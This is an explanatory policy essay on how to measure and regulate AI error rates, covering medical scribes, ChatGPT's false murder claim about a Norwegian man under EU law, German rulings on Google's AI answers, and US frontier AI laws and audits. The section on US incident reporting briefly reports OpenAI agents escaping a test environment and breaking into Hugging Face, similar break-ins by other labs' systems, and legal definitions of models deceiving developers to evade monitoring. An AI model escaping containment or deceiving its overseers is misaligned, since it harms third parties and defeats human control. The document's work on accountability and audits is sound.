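Pieces Technologies, a company based in Dallas, advertised an error rate thousands of times lower than any of these. It sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. The software works from medical records rather than recorded conversations. Its output is easier to check because the records still exist afterwards.

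Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 1,000, and later advertised a rate of less than one in 100,000. After a state investigation, the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced a settlement and said the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

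The announcement doesn't include an alternative rate, how Pieces calculated its own, or what the 100,000 counts. If the 100,000 refers to sentences, and a summary has 20 sentences, one severe hallucination per 100,000 is one per 5,000 summaries.

If the company meant summaries, then by the rule of three it would have to check 300,000 random summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. If it found one, it would have to check about 474,000 in total. At ten minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. The 2023 claim would have needed only 3,000 checks with no severe hallucinations.

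Software could do most of this work. A grader that catches 80% of severe hallucinations and wrongly flags one correct summary in 1,000 would have to screen 375,000 summaries, and people would review about 375 flags. If none of the flagged summaries contained a severe hallucination, that would support the claim. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough material. The hard part would be establishing that the grader catches 80%, which would take a large collection of severe hallucinations, real or planted.

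Even a well-supported figure would cover only errors that met the company's definition of "severe". Hospitals would also need that definition and the rate of all other errors.

Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one if the company asks. The settlement deals more with misleading error rates than with failure to publish one, so a company that advertises no error rate avoids this risk.

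### Notes that clinicians write themselves

Doctors have good reasons to want AI scribes. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician interviewed by JMIR, says his scribe lets him look at patients instead of his laptop and gets him home 30 minutes earlier. Larger studies have found that scribes save less time than that. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) describes one in which clinicians spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour shift.

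Clinicians' own notes contain errors too, so an AI scribe doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. Fox and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed comparison by a scribe vendor, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

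The largest comparison of AI scribes with people also found that the people wrote better notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study from the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their source, and the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. The gap was widest in the noisy visit, for which epocrates reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes.

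The clinicians in that study were writing for researchers, however, and may have taken more care than they would at the end of a full clinic. A smaller trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by an AI scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 for overall quality, and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, scoring 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With only 18 pairs, that small difference in accuracy could easily be chance. But scribes could also plausibly write tidier notes with slightly more false statements, which an overall quality score would hide.

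Defenders of AI scribes argue that errors in a draft matter less because a clinician reviews it, and doctors told JMIR that the notes are accurate after review. If 31% of drafts contain one error each and clinicians correct three quarters of them, about 8% of signed notes still contain an error. If clinicians correct only 40%, about 19% do.

Fox and colleagues describe another vendor's study that gives some reason to fear the lower catch rate. Across 385 consultations, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. Many of the software's flags may have been false alarms, but if they were all real, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes.

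As with police reports, careful review takes time. A doctor who saves 16 minutes over a shift of 20 patients saves 48 seconds per note, far too little to replay a consultation. "That saved time has now been replaced with the time that's required to review," Andrews told TechTarget.

In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) conclude that the risks outweigh the promised relief from burnout. If a patient refuses, the clinician writes the note. On the evidence so far, that note will probably contain fewer false statements than an AI-written one, especially if the room is noisy, but it may also leave more out.

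### Who has to check

In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered with Britain's medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices, according to the Ontario audit, which cites this as an example. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers generally certify such products themselves. Registration identifies who is responsible for a scribe but doesn't measure how often its notes are wrong. Vendors must separately meet NHS clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy.

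In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded much administrative and record-keeping software from the legal definition of a medical device. As a result, the Food and Drug Administration usually won't review an AI scribe that only drafts notes, though it may review one that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, but this requirement doesn't cover software that isn't legally a device.

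A 2024 federal rule required makers of certified health-record software to disclose how they had developed and tested predictive tools that support medical decisions. The rule was designed for tools such as sepsis alerts and is poorly suited to programs that only write up a conversation. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping many of these disclosure requirements.

None of these rules requires a hospital to compare a random sample of its notes with the recordings. This check would work for medical notes, as it would for police reports, if the hospital asked patients for permission to keep some recordings for a few weeks. Checking 400 random consultations at half an hour each would take 200 hours. If 31% of the drafts contained an error, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

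A purchasing agency could require such a check in its contracts. Supply Ontario told the auditors that all its scribe contracts now require vendors to provide an outside report on their security controls every year, but it did not promise a yearly report on accuracy.

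## European Union law applied to a chatbot's false statement about a person

Someone whom a chatbot describes falsely may never hear about the answer, because chatbots answer each user in private. That person may also have no contract that requires accuracy checks, unlike a hospital, which can write them into its contract with a scribe company. Three European Union laws give that person, researchers and regulators some ways to find out more: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA).

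### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

Some of the answer was true. Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story, and the age gap it gave was close to the real one. noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, listed these details in the complaint it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. The true details make the answer more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised the family would have some reason to believe the rest. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says he is most scared that someone could read the answer and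 believe it.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. OpenAI later told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT has since gained web search, which noyb accepts may make the story less likely to reappear. But Holmen still doesn't know whether anyone else was shown the story, or how often ChatGPT produces false criminal accusations against other people.

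### The accuracy principle

Norway is not in the EU, but it applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to keep the personal data it processes accurate, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that OpenAI broke this rule, and that the company's warnings to users about inaccurate output amount to an admission that its model can't comply. A taskforce of European data protection regulators had already concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but don't satisfy the accuracy principle.

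The GDPR also gives people the right to get a copy of the data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. These rights work well for a database. If a bank's records list a conviction that never happened, a clerk can find the entry and change it. A language model has no such entry for Holmen. Its billions of numerical parameters together determine how likely each next word is, and the ones that produced the murder story also help produce sentences about other people.

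That leaves a developer with four options, none of which is quite the same as correcting a record:

- Block the output. A filter can stop any answer that contains Holmen's name. This is quick, but it also stops true statements about him and about anyone who shares his name. It would miss a question about "the Trondheim father whose sons died in a pond".
- Search the web first. This helps when reliable pages exist, but there may be hardly any about a private person.
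- Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of correct answers. noyb wants the regulator to order this. It may fix the question in the examples without fixing other wordings or other languages.
- Retrain the model on different data. This is extremely expensive and might not help, because the murder story may never have been in the training data.

noyb couldn't determine why ChatGPT invented the story, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Without the cause, it is difficult to know which of these would work.

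Confirming that a fix has worked is also difficult. If one ChatGPT answer in 1,000 still contains the murder story, Holmen would have only a 2% chance of seeing it in 20 tries. A regulator would have to ask thousands of times, varying the wording and the language.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model doesn't store any, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. On that view, blocking the false answer would satisfy those rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said that December that the answer depends on the model, and that a developer who says its model is anonymous has to be able to show it.

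### Twenty months without a decision

noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway. When a company has its main European establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator normally leads. For OpenAI this is Ireland. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real power over the model, citing a LinkedIn search that found only 22 employees there. It didn't work. noyb's page on the case names the Irish Data Protection Commission as the lead authority, and in November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, the case was still pending. The last entry in its log dates from June 2025.

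An earlier complaint by the group took a similar route. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* describes it as a complaint about inaccurate data and the inability to access the personal information that ChatGPT processed. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator.

If the Irish regulator finds a violation, it can fine OpenAI up to 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It could also order OpenAI to correct or delete the data, which would require someone to settle what it means to correct a language model.

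### German courts and Google's AI answers

People in Germany have obtained faster decisions by suing over their reputations than by relying on the accuracy principle. The leading case, from a Munich regional court, concerned two affiliated publishers (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, someone searched Google for one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and then described subscription traps and frequent name changes.

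Google's system had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

The judges found that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because it combines and evaluates sources in its own words. They rejected Google's argument that it was only showing other people's information, which users could check by following the links. Google therefore couldn't rely on the DSA's protection for companies that merely host or link to what others write. Readers' awareness that AI can be wrong didn't help Google either, since an overview that everyone had to verify wouldn't be much use.

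The court banned most of the statements on May 28, less than four months after the publishers' first warning letter, and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It planned to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

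A court in Aachen issued a second order in September. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor whose name brought up another professor's criminal conviction in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to that position after a lawyer's letter. The court banned three versions of the text 27 days after the doctor's first message.

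The Munich court said Google could have checked its overview against the pages it was based on. That would have caught the error, since the pages didn't support the claim. The Aachen court said Google would have discovered that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a much weaker test because chatbots tend to agree with people who object. One that gave way to every complaint would also withdraw true statements about people's criminal convictions.

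Neither check fits Holmen's case perfectly. From noyb's description, the version of ChatGPT that gave the answer he complained about apparently didn't search the web, so there would be no source pages to compare. But an unsourced claim that someone murdered his children ought to be easy to flag once he has reported it.

German courts are applying similar reasoning to other companies. Pfitzer mentions a comparable decision against the social network X over its chatbot Grok, and *KI-Chatbots* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Hamm held a business responsible for what its chatbot told customers.

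These rulings help the claimants but reveal little about how often the systems are wrong. The claimants had to prove what Google's product had displayed. In Munich, Google said it didn't know whether the overviews had appeared, and the publishers relied on emails with copies attached. The judges did not decide whether a company can plead ignorance about its own search results. Pfitzer advises people to take screenshots showing the search terms, date and time, because the answer may differ next time. German civil procedure has nothing as broad as the American order that gave publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

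### Why the AI Act misses most chatbot answers

The AI Act has rules on accuracy, but the main ones apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, exams, credit scoring and some police and court work. A chatbot that answers general questions usually isn't on the list. If a recruitment product summarised Holmen's job application and called him a murderer, the company that sold it would have four relevant duties:

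| Article | What the provider must do | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically logs events | The provider and the deployer, who keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities on request |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state the measures in the instructions | The deployer, and in many cases the public |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | The provider, and authorities on request |
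| 73 | Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | The national authority |

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for recruitment tools. It requires providers to register most of these systems in a public EU database, along with their instructions, so an outsider should be able to read the declared accuracy figure. How useful that figure is will depend on what the provider counted and whom it tested the tool on.

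The logging duty in Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't expressly require a copy of every output. A log could show that the tool summarized Holmen's application at 10:14 without including the summary itself.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) shows how missing records limit an audit. She examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency for unfair treatment rather than factual errors. The agency used another company's search platform and had no record of the candidates the software left out, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. With five years of data, she could show that some groups did worse, but not whether the platform had wrongly excluded a particular person.

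Article 73 could apply to a false claim that someone committed murder, because the definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious harm to health. It would be odd if the same claim were reportable when it came from a recruitment tool but not when the recruiter got it from a general chatbot. However, an employer who turns a general chatbot into a screening tool may take on the provider's duties.

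None of these duties applies yet. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, and Galdón-Clavell gives December 2, 2027 as the new deadline for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The Munich judges also considered the AI Act and found that it would only have let the publishers complain to a regulator.

### What model developers must document

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A developer must document how it trained and tested each model and give the results of its evaluations to the AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data.

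OpenAI has signed the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to comply. Signatories fill in a standard form for each model, with details such as its design, training data and energy use, and keep it for ten years. But the form describes a model, and Holmen used a product with its own instructions, filters and (later) search engine. A complete form wouldn't show how often that product makes false statements about people.

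For the most powerful models, the code adds risk assessments and incident reports. It names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so an assessment could cover false statements about people. But a company could say very little about such statements and still cover all four named risks.

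### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has more potential because it gives outsiders access to data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these rules.

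It will then have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, reduce them, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission's list of risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' health, but not inaccurate answers. A chatbot's false claim that someone was convicted of murder would be covered only if it counted as a risk to fundamental rights, and a wrong dose only if it counted as a risk to health.

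It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, who are only some of its users in the EU. Many answers involve no search. The designation doesn't seem to separate search from chat, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess anyway. If they are wrong, the DSA would miss the kind of answer Holmen got, which apparently came from the model's memory rather than a search.

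No DSA auditor could have examined ChatGPT's accuracy yet, and the first audit report may not be public until 2028. AI Overviews have been subject to the law for longer, because the Commission designated Google Search in 2023. Google gave the Commission a risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. But in October 2025 a researcher at AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, called the details "mysterious".

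Even a thorough audit might not produce an error rate, because the auditor has to judge whether the company met its duties under the Digital Services Act, such as assessing its risks properly. An auditor could approve the risk assessment after reading the company's own tests, without checking any answers independently.

Researchers have a better chance under Article 40(4), which came into use in October 2025. The procedure has four steps:

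1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company is based, which for OpenAI and Google is Ireland. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce them.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses the funding and can keep the data safe.
3. The regulator sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.
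4. The researcher analyses the data, in a secure environment if necessary, and must publish the results free of charge.

The last step improves on the American copyright case, in which the experts who can read the conversations can't publish what they find. A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers publicly accessible data and is open to more researchers, but it is less useful for chatbots because most conversations are private.

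So far, requests and complaints about Google's AI search tools have focused on web traffic rather than accuracy. In one of the first Article 40(4) requests, AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI Overview. Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode after newspaper publishers complained. A German alliance's complaint, covered by Press Gazette, is also mainly about lost readers and advertising revenue. Publishers can count the clicks they lose, while people like Holmen mostly don't know that they have anything to complain about.

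### What Holmen, a researcher and a regulator can find out

Holmen can ask OpenAI for his account data and his own conversations, but it is much less certain that he can learn about other people's conversations that mention him. A stranger's chat about him contains both his personal data and the stranger's, and the GDPR lets a company withhold a copy that would harm someone else's rights.

One of noyb's requests might get around this. The group asked the regulator to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data during the investigation and to make the company notify everyone who had received the output. To comply, OpenAI would have to search its logs for the murder story. It could then tell Holmen how many people had seen the story without naming any of them. The search would miss conversations that OpenAI had already erased, so it gets less useful the longer the case is pending.

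From January 2027, a researcher could ask for a random sample of ChatGPT answers about named people who aren't public figures. If about 10% contained a false claim, about 860 answers would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. The claims would be hard to verify, because a researcher can't simply look up whether a stranger has a criminal record, and phoning the stranger to ask would itself violate their privacy. It would be more practical to check whether the sources cited in the answer support each claim, as the Munich court suggested, and to count claims with no source separately.

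Volunteers could provide the missing reference by asking a chatbot about themselves, as Holmen did. They could mark the answers better than any expert, and nobody would have to read a stranger's conversation. If 3,000 volunteers did this and none found an invented crime, the rate for people like them would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This requires no new law. However, volunteers with unusual names or many web pages about them might get different answers from everyone else.

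Regulators could find out the most about how often ChatGPT makes false statements about people. Under the GDPR, the Irish authority can demand any information it needs for its investigation, as well as access to the personal data OpenAI holds. Under the DSA, the Commission can make a designated company explain how it tests its algorithms, and under the AI Act it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself. A regulator could use any of these powers to ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT makes such statements, but none of the three laws requires it to ask or to publish the answer.

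### The case against wider duties

Lawmakers could extend the AI Act's logging and monitoring duties to every large chatbot. The main objection is privacy. The GDPR itself bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, and requiring OpenAI to store every conversation to protect Holmen's reputation would put hundreds of millions of other people at risk if the logs leaked.

A duty to be accurate about everyone could also backfire. To verify that Holmen isn't a murderer, a company would need reliable information about him, and to do this for everyone its users ask about, it would need a file on almost everyone. Europeans have good reasons not to want an American AI company to keep a register of who has a criminal record.

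Whether the objection about cost holds depends on what the duty requires. Google told the Munich court that liability for AI Overviews would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that it had neither explained nor substantiated this. Having a person verify every answer in advance would be impossible. But OpenAI could easily afford to check a random sample of 10,000 answers a year, even if a start-up could not. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users already spares small companies.

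Complaints also burden regulators. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian authority that received Holmen's complaint, reports that complaints from individuals rose by 105% in 2025. Many people now write them with AI tools, which makes them more numerous, more complex and slower to handle. A right to complain about every false sentence could leave regulators too little time for the serious cases.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that European law relies too heavily on accuracy, and that a more accurate chatbot may be more dangerous in some ways because people stop questioning it. This is a good reason not to treat a low error rate as proof of safety, but the rate is still worth knowing. A reader who knows that a chatbot gets one in ten answers about private individuals wrong has more reason to question it than a reader who has only seen a disclaimer.

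Random samples wouldn't replace complaints. If ChatGPT invents a serious crime in one answer out of 100,000, a sample of 10,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example. Someone in Holmen's position would still need a quick way to report the answer and get it blocked.

If a user asks about someone without a public profile, the simplest precaution may be for the chatbot not to answer from memory. It could say that it found no reliable source, which requires neither storing conversations nor keeping a file on anyone. Users would lose some true answers, for instance when checking a local builder or surgeon before choosing one.

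## Audits and disclosures of large AI developers in the United States

Three American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. These laws and promises deal almost entirely with catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. None of them requires a company to disclose how often its chatbot is wrong.

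### What the state laws require

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, whose core requirements are substantially the same as those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

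All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds cover the biggest chatbot makers, but generally not a company such as Axon that sells a product built on someone else's model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
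|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a safety framework from | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| State's first public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The framework is a document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors.

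The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The California law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the report to include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

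Neither list includes accuracy. These laws therefore did not require OpenAI to publish the error rates in its system cards, and OpenAI was free to stop publishing rates for typical use.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer that advertised a false hallucination rate wouldn't violate that rule. To act against that developer, a state would have to rely on its general laws against deceptive business practices, as Texas did with Pieces Technologies.

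Companies volunteer little of the missing information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, probably in part because the researchers added new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. How people use the models after release, and what effects this has, were among the topics companies disclosed least about. An outside tester would need that information to turn error rates on chosen questions into an estimate for real users.

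### Why a wrong answer isn't a reportable incident

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and the user dies. The developer would have to report the death only if it fitted one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in nearly identical words:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
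2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody stole the weights in this example, and the model deceived the user rather than its developer. Describing a chatbot that gives lethal advice as out of control would be a strained reading of the laws, since the product was answering a question, as it normally does. A lawyer might still argue for that reading because the laws don't define "loss of control".

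This leaves catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

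One overdose is far below the threshold. If the chatbot gave the same advice to 60 people in 60 conversations, the developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents. Even if a court treated them as one, bad medical advice isn't among the three kinds of conduct. Information that is already publicly available in a similar form doesn't count either, so the developer would have another defence if the wrong dose came from a website.

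ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons would not meet any of these tests either, because it physically injured no one and the laws don't mention harm to reputation.

The definitions are narrow even for the dangers lawmakers had in mind. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing site, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 also didn't cover later break-ins by systems from Anthropic and Meta. A spokeswoman for Governor Newsom told the site that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

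The public won't see the incident reports that developers file, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. If lawmakers added dangerous false answers to the definition of an incident and changed nothing else, the public would learn how many such answers companies had noticed and reported but, as with Charlotin's database of court cases, not the error rate.

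### What Illinois auditors will check

SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had included compulsory outside auditors in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach". Illinois later adopted a requirement for outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

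The version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how an audit works:

1. The developer hires and pays an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
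3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that two named executives will review the results of weapons-related tests before each release. The auditor would look for the test results, the executives' decision and its date. If the executives approved the release a week after it happened, the auditor should report that. This check is useful because a developer can easily fail to follow a framework that nobody checks.

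The same auditor would have no reason to check whether the released model gives correct answers about medicines, because the audit concerns compliance with the law, and the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. Even if a developer added a chapter on factual accuracy to its framework, the auditor might reasonably treat it as outside the audit's scope.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits, which examine what an AI system produces, from assurance, which also examines how the company built and managed it. Illinois calls its requirement an audit, but by these definitions it mostly covers the company's process, which is part of assurance. An auditor checking accuracy could mark a random sample of the system's answers without reviewing executives' meetings.

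### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City began enforcing an AI audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to choose between job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results.

Few employers published summaries. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13.

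The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software meets that test. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit on an employer's website and can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, concluded that it didn't apply or doesn't use such software.

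Illinois is less likely to have this problem, because computing power and revenue are much easier to verify than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. A missing audit from a famous company with billions in revenue would also be obvious.

Another weakness of Local Law 144, which the Illinois law shares, is that it doesn't require anyone to check whether the system is right. The city's audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool that rejected the best applicants in every group at the same rate would pass.

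### The White House accord and federal purchasing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

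Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Board reviews and standards on internal controls are due in January.

The companies will hire auditors before the standards are due, which is odd because an audit checks something against a standard. Until then, an auditor could mostly check whether a company follows its own policies. The late deadline leaves time to add accuracy to the standards, but the accord's stated subjects give little reason to expect that.

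The federal government has addressed accuracy more directly in its rules for buying AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order's name for the accuracy requirement is "truth-seeking".

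The order sets no maximum error rate, and a model can prioritise accuracy and still get one answer in ten wrong. If agencies accept a vendor's statement alone as evidence that its model seeks the truth, they will learn as little as Supply Ontario did when it accepted such statements from AI scribe companies.

Agencies can measure the accuracy of the chatbots they deploy without depending on vendors, and few other organisations are so well placed to do it. A benefits office that gives its staff a chatbot can keep the conversation logs, subject to privacy rules, and its own experts know the benefit rules well enough to mark the answers. If they checked 1,000 random answers and found that 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The office could publish the result and include a right to repeat the check in its next contract.

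### Assessors who work inside the companies

The most informative outside checks may come from private agreements rather than laws. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and agents, access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

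OpenAI followed a month later with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a large improvement on the access METR got after the Hugging Face break-in. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes that investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

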